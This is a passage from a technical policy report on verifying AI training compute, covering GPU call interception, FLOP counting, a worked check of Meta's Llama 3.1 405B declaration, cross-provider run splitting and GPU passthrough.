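| Launch of a kernel with arbitrary code | cudaLaunchKernel | Does not follow from the arguments |

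More than half of the calls that Wei and colleagues observed had known effects, meaning that they fell outside the last category. The share of the arithmetic that a verifier could count from those calls may be very different, because calls vary enormously in size. Adding a number to every entry in the result of the example multiplication takes about $4.4 \times 10^8$ operations, 1/32,768 as many as the multiplication itself. A verifier could therefore use crude overestimates for kernels that process entries one at a time and concentrate on those that might multiply matrices.

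Launch calls do not list the matrix dimensions, even for cuBLAS's own kernels. A verifier would therefore do best to record both the library calls, which identify each operation and its dimensions, and the launch calls, which also cover kernels launched outside the library. It would then match the two records to avoid counting any multiplication twice.

### Opaque launches

Kernels the customer wrote start through a general launch call whose arguments have no fixed layout. Nvidia's compiler generates the layout, which is not available to the interception layer. Shukla and colleagues ran into this problem while building Singularity's device proxy, which must know the layout to forward the arguments. Their proxy runs cuobjdump, an Nvidia tool that reads compiled GPU code, extracts a description of each kernel's parameters, and keeps the result for later calls. For kernels the program compiles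 while running, the proxy intercepts the compilation call and reads the parameters from the PTX, Nvidia's intermediate assembly language.

This shows what the proxy must send, but little about what the kernel does. An argument may be the address of a buffer in GPU memory that contains further addresses, and so on through several levels. Singularity skips duplicate weight updates, and to check that skipping them is safe, it sometimes has to identify which buffers an operation changed. It does this by comparing checksums of the buffers' contents from before and after the operation, during the first minibatch and periodically after that. Checksums show what changed in memory but not how many operations the kernel performed, since a kernel can perform a trillion operations and then write a single number.

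PhoenixOS has to guess which buffers a kernel will use before the kernel runs. It keeps a list of every buffer the program has allocated. When the program launches a custom kernel, PhoenixOS compares each argument with the address ranges on the list. If an argument falls inside a buffer's range, PhoenixOS treats the whole buffer as used. Parameter types narrow the guess. For example, a pointer that the kernel may only read through cannot indicate a write. If a parameter is a structure with unknown contents, PhoenixOS treats every eight-byte piece of it as a possible address.

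It then checks the guess by running a modified copy of the kernel, which Wei and colleagues call a twin. Before each write to GPU memory, the twin checks that the address lies within an expected buffer and reports any address that does not. The system uses twins only while saving or restoring a program, and they slowed the tested workloads by 1 to 12 percent.

The guesses were rarely wrong. Wei and colleagues found no failures in their main AI workloads, so they tested 804 kernels from five other collections, including hand-optimized kernels for language models and code generated by AI compilers. Only one kernel failed, in 20 of roughly 307,000 executions. It came from an older supercomputing benchmark and read a buffer through a global variable that was not among the launch arguments.

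For a verifier, a list of buffers is useful because buffers have sizes. If a kernel multiplies two matrices, and three buffers hold exactly its inputs and its result, the sizes are enough to work out the cost:

$$2mnk = 2\sqrt{(mk)(kn)(mn)}$$

The three products under the root are the numbers of entries in the three matrices. Nobody appears to have tested this estimate, and ordinary software could make it wrong. PyTorch reuses freed memory, so a buffer can be larger than the matrix inside it. The verifier would still need reason to believe that the kernel multiplies matrices. A hostile tenant could also put all its data in one huge buffer, or hide addresses in global variables, which the supercomputing kernel used for innocent reasons. The success rate that Wei and colleagues report comes from programs whose developers had no reason to use either tactic.

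Reading the kernel's code would be a more direct way to count operations. On recent Nvidia GPUs, for example, one instruction multiplies a 16 by 16 block of numbers by a 16 by 8 block, which takes 4,096 operations. The launch call gives the number of threads, and in a simple kernel the code and the arguments determine how often the threads execute each instruction. But no tool can work out the count for every possible program, because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish (the halting problem). Petrie and Aarne mention this problem but are unsure how much it matters for accelerator workloads. They suggest avoiding it by logging operations as the chip performs them.

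A modified kernel could do that logging. PhoenixOS shows that a system can automatically insert checks into kernels it has never seen, and a verifier could insert counters instead. The slowdown might be quite different from that of PhoenixOS, which needed twins (copies of kernels with checks added) for only a minority of kernels, 12 percent in one language-model test. The twins also checked memory accesses and not arithmetic, and a verifier would have to run its counters for months. PhoenixOS modifies kernels at the level of PTX, so an operator who copied its method would have to require PTX from customers, some of whom may prefer to supply only machine code.

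### Predicting training time from intercepted calls

The best evidence that intercepted calls capture the structure of training comes from *MAYA* (Yarlagadda, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a tool built to predict how long a training job would take on a cluster without using the cluster. Developers can divide the same job among GPUs in many ways, and a poor choice can raise the cost considerably. With MAYA, they can try out the options on a machine that has no GPUs.

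The developer runs the normal training script, and a preloaded library of about 2,500 lines intercepts its calls to CUDA, cuBLAS, cuDNN (Nvidia's library of neural-network routines) and NCCL (its library for communication between GPUs). The library records the shapes of the inputs and outputs, the number format, the memory layout and any pattern of zeros in the data, then returns control to the script without executing a kernel. When the script queries how much GPU memory is free, the library returns a realistic figure so that PyTorch manages memory as usual. This works because training programs issue the same calls in each iteration, more or less regardless of the results of the arithmetic.

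Some operations can be identified only from several calls. A program may set up a cuBLAS multiplication in separate calls before the one that starts it, so MAYA keeps track of the earlier settings and assembles a full description. It then merges the logs of all the workers in the job, matching their communication calls by identifier and sequence number. Statistical models trained on benchmark measurements estimate each kernel's run time, and a simulator combines these estimates into a prediction for the whole job, including the time workers spend waiting for one another.

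Yarlagadda and colleagues compared the predictions with measured times for two GPT-3 models, with 2.7 and 18.4 billion parameters, on clusters of V100 and H100 GPUs. They summarize the error as less than 5 percent, but it was higher in some tests. On eight V100s, about 65 percent of the tested configurations came within 1 percent of the measured time. On 64 H100s, about 90 percent came within 1 percent according to the paper's text, or within 10 percent according to a figure caption. For ResNet152, an image model, just over half of the configurations came within 5 percent. Even the weaker results are good for a tool that performs none of the arithmetic, and the competing tools had errors of 10 to 1,000 percent on the H100 cluster.

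The researchers also simulated a 16,000-H100 job in 25 minutes. They had no cluster of that size to check the result against, so the test shows that the method is fast at that scale but not that it is accurate.

MAYA is encouraging evidence for using call records, because its log came from unmodified training code and had enough detail to reconstruct a distributed job. For a matrix multiplication, the verifier can put the recorded shapes directly into the formula for the number of operations. However, the 5 percent figure does not apply to a count of operations. MAYA's models can predict a kernel's running time at a given shape from benchmarks, without any information about how many operations the kernel performs, so the predicted time could be accurate even when the count is badly wrong.

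MAYA also assumes cooperative code, since a hostile tenant could bypass the library that intercepts its calls. A program could detect that there is no GPU by multiplying two small matrices and checking the answer, and then issue different calls from the ones it would make on a real machine.

### One call, a great deal of work

Stoyanov and colleagues listed CUDA graphs, sets of kernels that a program starts with a single call, as a problem for interception, but Wei and colleagues consider them manageable. A program can add kernels to a graph explicitly or have the driver capture them from a stream, and either way it must make driver calls that an interception layer can record. The verifier could count the graph's operations once and multiply by the number of times the program runs it. The layer would also need to catch any calls that change the graph's arguments between runs.

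Operations are harder to count in fused kernels, which combine several operations to avoid moving intermediate results in and out of memory. Fusion hardly affects the count when a kernel multiplies two matrices and then applies a simple function to the result. At the extreme, though, one kernel could run a whole model by working through a list of tasks in GPU memory, and the call record would show only one launch and an address.

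A resident kernel stays on the chip and waits for more work. The host writes each new task into memory that the kernel checks, without making another launch call. The verifier is then back to estimating from chips and hours, because the record can only establish that the work did not exceed the chip's peak speed multiplied by the kernel's running time. For an H100, that limit is $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per hour, or roughly 250,000 of the example multiplications.

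A kernel running on an Nvidia GPU can also launch other kernels. These launches do not pass through the host, so even a complete log of the host's calls would omit them. CUDA normally treats the first kernel as unfinished until the kernels it launched have finished, so the time limit at least covers their work.

Finally, the amount of work can depend on data that the host never sees. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The routing depends on the data, so nobody can list the resulting operations in advance. This may not matter much for cooperative code. If the model sends each token to two experts of equal size, the number of operations is the same whichever two it picks. But if a loop runs until some computed value is small enough, the number of operations does depend on the data.

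An operator could handle many of these cases by restricting what runs. The proxy loads the kernels, so it could reject code that launches further kernels, stop any kernel that runs for too long, and require a formula for each custom kernel's operation count. Petrie and Aarne consider similar ideas for their own hardware. In one, developers declare each operation, and a trusted processor recomputes random parts of the results to check them. In another, developers can use the chips only through a framework with a limited set of functions.

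Recomputing results would catch a kernel that did not perform the declared multiplication, but not one that performed it and then did secret work, so the verifier would still need the time limit. Restricting kernels would also slow honest customers' programs somewhat, since fused and resident kernels are used largely for speed.

### Which operations belong in the total

Even with a log of every operation, we have to choose what to count. The number format is the easiest choice. The formula gives $2mnk$ whether the matrices contain 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating-point numbers, and California's law covers both integer and floating-point operations. The format matters here mainly because it changes the chip's peak speed, and thus the limit on how much work could be hidden.

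Sparsity makes the count ambiguous. Recent Nvidia GPUs can skip half of the multiplications if at least two weights in every group of four adjacent weights are zero. The formula then gives twice as many operations as the chip performs. MAYA's log includes patterns of zeros because they affect run time, and a call record could include them too. A regulator would still have to decide whether to count the skipped operations.

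Recomputation can make a bigger difference to the total. To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results during the forward pass, in which the model produces its output, and recompute them during the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. For each large multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass normally needs two of the same size. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from three multiplications to four, an increase of a third. Yarlagadda and colleagues include recomputation among the settings that MAYA can switch on or off. A call record includes the repeated work because the chip performs it, but a developer who estimates compute from the size of the model might leave it out, so a count from the record could be a third higher than an honest estimate for the same run.

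### Adding up a cluster

Adding up operations over thousands of chips is simple, but the logs could be very large. Petrie and Aarne suppose that an accelerator processes 10 kernels per second and that each takes one kilobyte to describe, so 100,000 accelerators would produce one gigabyte per second. Ten kernels per second is probably much too low. An H100 at peak speed could finish the example multiplication 69 times per second, or about 550 times if each multiplication were split across eight chips. At 550 kernels per second, the total would rise to 55 gigabytes per second.

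Much of this data would be repetitive. MAYA computes a running hash, a short fingerprint, of each worker's sequence of operations, and when two workers match, it stops emulating one of them. In a 64-GPU job that splits each multiplication among eight GPUs and runs eight copies of the model, a single worker can represent all 64. A verifier could likewise use hashes to interpret each distinct sequence only once. Unlike MAYA, it would have to keep logging every worker, because a tenant could change what a worker does after the first iteration.

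The verifier also has to decide which operations belong to the same model. Petrie and Aarne worry that a developer could present one large run as several unrelated smaller ones, so they propose that each device keep a running tally of the operations on every accelerator that could have influenced its data. The tally would take about 30 megabytes for a million accelerators. Data from outside the cluster could contain the results of an earlier run, so an auditor would have to vouch for it, or the system would have to delay it. If each run had a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP and reusing its results meant a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP.

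This method is still a sketch, designed for trusted hardware on each accelerator's network connection. A device proxy that forwards communication calls could presumably keep the same count in software. Either version would tend to overcount, because an operation that could have influenced a model may not have done so.

### Counters on the chip

Hardware performance counters can count operations without interpreting calls. A counter is a circuit that adds one to a total each time the chip executes a particular kind of instruction. It counts work inside graphs, fused kernels, resident kernels and data-dependent loops, regardless of how that work started. Petrie and Aarne list both counters and kernel monitoring as possible sources of FLOP counts, but they give no measurements of either method's accuracy.

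Matrix instructions differ in size, so the instruction count from a chip's counters can be converted into a count of operations only if the chip's maker explains exactly what each counter measures. The total also doesn't show the dimensions of the matrices or which model they belong to, so it is less intrusive than a call record but also less useful for deciding what a customer was doing.

A call record should give the more informative count when a customer mostly uses standard libraries, because it ties operations to particular multiplications. The counters are likely to give the better total when the work runs mainly inside custom or resident kernels, as long as the customer cannot reset them or switch them off.

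## Checking the count against a declared run

An operation count shows how much arithmetic the recorded chips performed. To judge whether a developer has reported a training run honestly, the verifier also needs the developer's description of the run, detailed enough to predict what the call record should contain. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers collect declarations from customers with enough hardware to train a frontier model, check those declarations with automated tools, and investigate further when the result is unclear.

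### What a developer would have to declare

A declaration that gave only a total would leave the verifier with one number to test. It would be more useful if it also stated the model's dimensions, the amount of training data, the number format, how the work is divided across chips, the chips used, and the start and end dates. Meta has published most of these details for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the models it released in July 2024. The figures below come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024), except for the chip-hours, which come from the copy of Meta's model card in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. The last column is an inference about what a call record could contain.

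| Declared item | Llama 3.1 405B | Evidence in the call record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 405 billion parameters, 126 layers | Dimensions and number of the matrix multiplications |
| Training data | 15.6 trillion tokens | Tokens per step, multiplied by the number of steps |
| Number format | 16-bit floating point | Format arguments in library calls |
| Layout | 8 × 16 × 128 chips | Size and membership of communication groups |
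| Hardware | Up to 16,384 H100s | Identity of the chip behind each device proxy |
| Chip time | 30.84 million GPU-hours | Times of the first and last calls on each chip |
| Recomputation | None for sequences of 8,192 tokens | Repeated forward-pass multiplications |

### Six operations per parameter per token

Developers commonly estimate training compute with a simple rule:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes twice as much work, so it adds four more. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives

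$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.79 \times 10^{25}$$

Meta reports $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for pre-training, the long initial stage in which the model learns to predict text. This is nearly four times the European threshold but well below California's.

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the same rule to compare open models. For mixture-of-experts models, it sets $N$ to the number of parameters active for each token, so a declaration for such a model would need both the total and the active number. Declarations should also give exact figures. The paper's table lists Tri-7B with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, which would give $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, but the table lists $9.3 \times 10^{22}$. The model probably has closer to 7.8 billion parameters, in which case rounding alone would account for the 11 percent difference.

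The rule also leaves out part of the work in attention, the operation that lets a model relate each token to the others in a sequence. This part involves no parameters, and its cost per token grows with the length of the sequence. In a training benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia puts the cost at $2.17 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per sequence, and its example uses sequences of 8,192 tokens. The six-operations rule gives $1.99 \times 10^{16}$, or 8 percent less. A standard formula for the missing attention work, with $L$ layers of width $d$ and sequences of $s$ tokens, explains nearly all of the difference:

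$$12 L s d = 12 \times 126 \times 8{,}192 \times 16{,}384 \approx 2.0 \times 10^{11} \text{ FLOP per token}$$

If every Llama sequence had taken as many FLOP as Nvidia's figure, the whole run would have taken about $4.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A call record could therefore show a total 9 percent above Meta's even though Meta reported honestly. The excess would be smaller if the attention kernel skipped comparisons between a token and later ones, which the model ignores and which make up roughly half of all comparisons.

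Longer sequences widen the gap. Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens while extending the sequence length in six stages to 128K (131,072 tokens). At that length, the formula gives $3.2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per token for attention, more than the $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ for everything else. If all 800 billion tokens had been in full-length sequences, attention would have added $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 7 percent of the declared total. A verifier therefore needs to know how many tokens the developer trained on at each sequence length.

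### The ceiling from chip-hours

The chip-hours allow a check that does not depend on the model's design. At the H100's 16-bit peak of $989 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per second, 30.84 million hours could have yielded at most

$$30.84 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \approx 1.10 \times 10^{26}$$

The declared total is 34.5 percent of this ceiling, so it is physically possible. But the ceiling is above California's threshold of $10^{26}$, so a regulator with only billing records could not have ruled out that Llama 3.1 405B crossed the threshold.

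Most of the gap between the total and the ceiling is ordinary inefficiency. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports utilization of 38 to 43 percent, depending on the number of chips and the sequence length. Chips lose time when they wait for data or for one another. Failures and maintenance also interrupted the run, although Meta says it spent over 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training. If its utilization figures include attention, as Nvidia's formula does, the total to compare with the ceiling is about $4.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or 37.6 percent of it. Utilization of 41 percent for 92 percent of the time would produce almost exactly this share. The model card's hours might also include fine-tuning after pre-training, which would explain some of the gap.

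Recomputation is probably not a large part of the explanation, because Meta saved enough memory by other means to train on sequences of 8,192 tokens without recomputing intermediate results. If it had repeated the entire forward pass, the chips would have performed about $5.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a third more than the six-operations rule gives, and Meta's reported utilization would not have counted the extra third. A call record that showed so much repetition would contradict the published description of the run.

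A verifier needs to check the dates as carefully as the operations. Meta describes the 54-day period as a snapshot and uses it only to report interruptions, though people often quote it as the length of this training run. Even with all 16,384 chips running continuously, 30.84 million chip-hours would take 78 days. A verifier who mistook the 54 days for the whole run would calculate a utilization of 50 percent from the declared total, higher than anything Meta reports, and might wrongly suspect Meta of using undeclared chips.

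The overall ratio of 34.5 percent is close to the 34 percent utilization that Heim and colleagues assumed in their example of a $10^{26}$ FLOP run, so that part of their estimate looks realistic.

### Steps, communication and weight updates

Totals can agree by coincidence, so the verifier should also check how the work is organized. In each training step, the backward pass calculates weight changes from one batch of tokens, and an optimizer applies them. Meta used batches of about 16.8 million tokens for most of its run, so each step took $4.1 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP by the six-operations rule. At Meta's reported speed of $400 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per second per chip, 16,384 chips need about six seconds per step.

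The declared batch sizes also imply a number of steps. Meta began with batches of about 4 million tokens, doubled them after 252 million tokens, and doubled them again after 2.87 trillion. At these sizes, 15.6 trillion tokens take roughly 1.1 million steps. The verifier could compare this with the number of optimizer updates in the record and with the 1.2 million steps over which Meta planned to lower the learning rate, although a developer may not train for exactly as long as planned.

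The record would contain some steps more than once. During the 54-day snapshot, the job stopped 466 times, including 47 planned interruptions. After a stop, a job normally resumes from its last saved state and repeats the steps it had run since then. A verifier should expect these repetitions to follow interruptions and start from a saved state. It should also tolerate small variations in speed. Meta found that throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, because the chips ran slower in the midday heat.

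A verifier can use communication calls to confirm the declared layout. Meta split each multiplication among 8 chips, divided the layers into 16 stages, and ran 128 copies of this arrangement on different data, which accounts for all 16,384 chips. The record should show groups of 8 chips exchanging partial results within each layer, point-to-point transfers between stages, and groups of 128 combining their weight changes at each step. Meta also put one layer fewer in each of the first and last stages, so the record should show multiplications for seven layers on the chips in those two stages and for eight layers on the chips in each of the others, for a total of 126 layers.

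Meta already recorded some of this information to diagnose faults. It used PyTorch's flight recorder to log every communication event and its duration, and switched on more detailed tracing when needed. This is good evidence that logging communication is practical on a cluster of 16,000 chips. However, the flight recorder runs inside the developer's software and writes to a ring buffer, which overwrites old entries, so a verifier would need a protected, permanent copy. Meta also used a modified version of NCCL, which an interception layer would have to support.

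A call log does not prove how the chips are physically connected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes encrypted links between chips to confirm a cluster's configuration. The verifier could then check whether the groups in the call log match the connections the hardware reports.

The backward pass leaves a recognizable pattern in the dimensions of the multiplications. In the earlier example from one Llama layer, the forward pass multiplies an 8,192 × 16,384 matrix of token data by a 16,384 × 53,248 matrix of weights. The backward pass then performs two more multiplications of equal cost:

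- An 8,192 × 53,248 matrix times a 53,248 × 16,384 one gives the corrections to pass back to the previous layer.
- A 16,384 × 8,192 matrix times an 8,192 × 53,248 one gives the changes to the weights.

A trained model answering questions needs only the forward multiplication. The weight-change multiplication is stronger evidence of training than the other multiplication in the backward pass, because it sums contributions from all 8,192 tokens into a matrix with the same shape as the weights.

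The optimizer step does little arithmetic but is easy to recognize in cooperative code. Meta used AdamW, which stores two running averages for each weight. With the work divided among all 16,384 chips, each updates about 25 million weights per step. The record should show kernels that read and write buffers of that size after the groups of 128 have combined their changes.

These patterns are more useful for confirming an honest declaration than for exposing a dishonest one. A tenant could put the backward multiplications inside a custom kernel, where the verifier could not see their dimensions. A few training methods also avoid the backward pass, although developers rarely use them for large models. The verifier should therefore treat unexplained arithmetic as possible training even when it finds no sign of a backward pass.

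### Deciding what the total should include

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on estimating compute. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, the annex lets developers use either of the two methods used above, tracking their GPU usage or calculating the operations from the model's architecture, and provides worked examples.

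Developers may have to estimate the total before training ends. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that they must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold or they expect it to. They must also state the estimated compute and how they calculated it. A call record could show when a run crossed the threshold, but not what its total will be. By the six-operations rule, Llama 3.1 405B would have crossed it after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training.

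The European total covers more than pre-training. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work that improves the model's capabilities. Synthetic data is training material generated by a model, so producing it needs only forward passes. A verifier who counted only work with a backward pass would miss this computation.

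Llama's fine-tuning shows how this could happen. For each prompt, Meta typically generated between 10 and 30 answers and used another model to choose the best one for training. The call record for these jobs would look like ordinary use of a finished model and would not show that the answers later became training data. The developer would have to list such jobs in its declaration so that the verifier could find them in the record and add them to the total.

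The verifier and the developer also need to agree on how closely their totals must match. For an honestly declared run, the count could exceed the six-operations estimate by 9 percent because of attention and by another third because of recomputation. A tolerance that allowed for both would have to be about 45 percent. On a run of Llama's size, that would leave room for $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ hidden operations, enough to train a second model above the European threshold. It would be better to require developers to declare attention, recomputation and repeated steps separately, so that the tolerance needs to cover only measurement errors.

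### Accounting for the remaining chip-hours

A declaration can be accurate and still leave out another run, so the verifier also has to account for the rest of the developer's hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an argument by elimination. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips were doing, the verifier confirms the entries, and the data center then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

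*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking declared uses of compute and ruling out undeclared ones. To rule out undeclared uses, the verifier has to account for the chips in known data centers and establish that nobody has hidden other data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Call interception could help only with known data centers. To locate chips, Scher and Thiergart suggest physical inspections, security cameras and monitoring of the chip supply chain.

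Suppose that a verifier can explain all but 500 of a developer's H100s over a period of 90 days. At 40 percent utilization, those chips could have performed

$$500 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \times 0.4 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is 1.5 percent of California's threshold and 15 percent of the European one, so the missing chips could not have trained a new model above either threshold on their own. A cautious verifier would assume full utilization and the faster 8-bit formats, which raises the figure to $7.7 \times 10^{24}$, still below both thresholds but only narrowly below the European one. Under those assumptions, a gap of a year instead of 90 days would be enough to exceed the European threshold.

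At 40 percent utilization, about 3,250 unrecorded chips could reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in 90 days, and 32,500 could reach $10^{26}$. In a data center with 100,000 chips, the verifier would have to account for almost 97 percent of them to rule out a violation of the lower threshold, but only 68 percent for the higher one.

These figures assume that the hidden run trains a model from scratch, but it could instead continue training a declared one. If a developer reported a model at $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, another $10^{24}$ would take it over California's threshold, and the 500 missing chips could supply that in about 60 days. The acceptable gap therefore depends on how close the developer's declared models are to the threshold.

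Unused capacity on the recorded chips can matter much more than a few missing chips. For Llama 3.1 405B, the difference between the chip-hour ceiling and the declared total is about $7.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 47 times what the 500 missing chips could provide. A verifier that knows only how long the developer held the chips cannot tell whether they were idle for the rest of the time or doing other work.

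One response is to estimate how efficiently the declared job could have run. If the best possible utilization was 43 percent and Meta achieved 41 percent, there was little room for a second job that competed for the same resources. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate as an open research problem. The estimate would also need to account for secret jobs designed to run while the declared one waits for communication, since these might use time that no improvement to the declared job could recover.

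A complete call record would solve much of this problem. It would show when the chip is idle, because no kernel is running and no launch is waiting. Multiplications run by the proxy's own vendor libraries have known operation counts, so only custom kernels would remain uncertain. This is the main advantage of a call record over billing data for the elimination argument, but it is lost if the tenant can bypass the proxy to reach the chip.

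Scher and Thiergart say that making the whole argument work in practice is non-trivial for most ways of classifying chip activity. Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Neither paper's case depends on intercepting accelerator calls, so the advantage described here is an inference from how the calls work.

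### One total, many possible models

Even a perfect match between the declared and recorded totals would not identify the model, because the six-operations rule depends only on the product of parameters and tokens. A model with half of Llama's parameters and twice its training tokens would have the same total.

The dimensions in the call record would distinguish those two models because they show the width of the layers. But two runs with the same architecture, batch size and number of steps can produce nearly identical call records, even if one model trains on web pages and the other on genetic sequences. Meta changed its data mix several times during training, for instance to include more mathematics and non-English text, and the multiplications would have had the same dimensions throughout.

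The record also does not establish where the weights came from. A developer could start with a model it had trained elsewhere, declare only the new work, and produce a log that matches the declaration. The start of the log might contain a clue, since a new model usually gets random initial weights, while an existing model's weights have to be copied into the chips' memory. But jobs also load saved weights after every interruption, so the verifier would need the whole history of the run to tell whether the loaded weights came from that run or from an earlier model.

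A matching log also does not show that the model a developer later hands over for testing came from this run. To link a model to a run, the verifier would need evidence about the data and weights, for example from re-running selected parts of the training.

These limits matter less for a law that applies above a compute threshold. A verifier with the correct total can often establish, without knowing what the model can do, that the developer has to follow the law. A correct total would be of little use for a treaty that banned training on certain kinds of data.

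### Runs split across providers

A developer could keep its total at each provider below the threshold by splitting one model's training across several data centers. Heim and colleagues consider this relatively easy to detect when one provider owns all the data centers, because it can combine its own records. Detection is considerably harder when no single provider has all the records.

The simplest way to split a run is to train for a while at one provider, save the model and continue at another. For a model of Llama's size, the weights take about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and AdamW's running averages usually add a few terabytes. Providers already meter data that enters and leaves their clusters, so they could notice the transfer. But customers have ordinary reasons to download a finished model, and a large training dataset can be bigger than the saved model, so the transfer would justify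 asking the customer about it but would be weak evidence on its own.

A developer could also train at several sites at once and regularly combine their weight changes. If two sites did this at every step for a model like Llama, each would have to send about 1.6 terabytes roughly every six seconds. That is about 2 terabits per second, or the capacity of five or six of the 400-gigabit links that Meta used inside its cluster. A provider that monitored outside traffic should notice this much data. But the sites could send less data by combining their changes less often, and Scher and Thiergart regard progress in distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification.

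Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. At 40 percent utilization for 90 days, each group of H100s would provide $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so seven groups would together exceed $10^{26}$. The verifier might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centers, or it could limit the connections between chips. In one of their examples, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text that a finished model produces but not the data that training sites must exchange. Limiting connections this way would require physical access to the hardware but no access to the customer's code.

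Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold would discourage developers from splitting a training run across providers. In their view, a new generation of models generally needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is slightly above the compute used to train the largest current models, a developer of the next generation would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Few providers have enough hardware, and coordinating so many would be slow and conspicuous.

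The argument is strong for a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP when the threshold is $10^{26}$, but much weaker for a run of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$, which a developer could split between two providers. It also depends on regulators raising the threshold as models grow. Crowell & Moring counted a handful of models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by mid-2026, so a developer might now have good reason to hide a run only slightly above the threshold.

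Providers could respond by pooling their records. Heim and colleagues propose a way to do this that would protect customers' privacy, but acknowledge that details of training runs are commercially sensitive and that sharing them could raise antitrust concerns. At a minimum, providers would need to combine each customer's total operations, rate of computation and dates of use. They would also need to establish who controls each account, because a developer could rent chips through several companies. Heim and colleagues point to banks' enhanced checks on high-risk customers, which can include investigating who ultimately owns a company.

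Call records could help providers recognize parts of the same run under different customer names. For example, two customers might train models with the same number of layers, the same dimensions and the same batch size, one starting soon after the other stopped. Providers would first have to correct for how each customer divided the work among chips, since splitting a multiplication among 16 chips instead of 8 changes the dimensions in each chip's log. Some matches would be false alarms, because many unrelated customers fine-tune the same public models. The more precisely providers described a customer's model to each other, the more of its design they would reveal to potential competitors.

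Pooling also works only if every relevant provider participates. A developer could place some of the work in a country that does not require providers to participate, or in its own data center. For in-house data centers, Heim and colleagues suggest closer outside scrutiny, whistleblower programs and perhaps direct inspections by the regulator.

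## When software reaches the device directly

A device proxy can record every call only if the guest has no other route to the accelerator. Passthrough gives the guest such a route, and cloud providers have commonly used it to rent out GPUs.

### One register write per submission

Nvidia's register manual for its Volta GPUs shows why an ordinary launch does not need the operating system. After queuing the commands, the driver writes a channel's number to the doorbell register. A channel is a stream of work with its own queue. Drivers can map the block containing this register into an ordinary program's memory, so the program can write to it directly.

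Under passthrough, the hypervisor maps the device's registers into the guest's address space, and the guest's driver maps the doorbell into the training program's. Yu, Peters and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Virtualization of Accelerators*, explain that guests get native performance and can use the vendor's normal drivers, but that their communication with the device bypasses the virtualization layer. A launch takes a few writes to memory and one to the doorbell, none of which pauses the guest and hands control to the hypervisor.

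Switching to another maker's GPUs would not make submissions visible to the hypervisor again. The Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues* describes a similar design for AMD GPUs, in which a program asks the driver once to create a queue and then submits work to it directly. According to Microsoft's *User mode work submission*, most current or upcoming GPUs that support hardware scheduling also support doorbells.

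The hypervisor can still log when it assigns or resets a device. It also controls which memory the device can reach, but it usually maps all of the guest's memory at the start, so the mappings reveal little about individual jobs.

Interrupts, the signals a device can send when it finishes a task, are not a reliable substitute for launches either. *Disengaged Scheduling for Fair, Protected Access to Fast Computational Accelerators* (Menychtas, Shen and Scott, 2014) notes that makers such as Nvidia avoid them for efficiency. Instead, the GPU changes a value in memory when it finishes, and the program checks that value.

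The hypervisor could also read the command buffers from the guest's memory at regular intervals. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* rejects such polling because it might miss some submissions, and reading while the driver is writing might return corrupted data.

### Partitioned chips and bare metal

Providers can give customers direct access in several ways, which leave different amounts of information on the provider's side.

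| Access method | Route of a launch | What the provider's host software can log |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-device passthrough | Guest to chip | Which guest held the chip, and when |
| SR-IOV | Guest to its virtual device on the chip | Which guest held each virtual device, and when |
| Mediated passthrough | Depends on the product; through the host with GVT-g | Up to the start and end of each request |
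| Bare-metal rental | Customer's operating system to chip | None on the rented server |

Yu and colleagues point out that SR-IOV leaves the hardware to divide a device among guests. In 2019 very few GPUs supported it, and those gave each guest a fixed share. A fixed share could give the verifier a lower ceiling on the guest's computation than a whole GPU would. But a large training job fills whole GPUs, so the provider has little reason to divide them.

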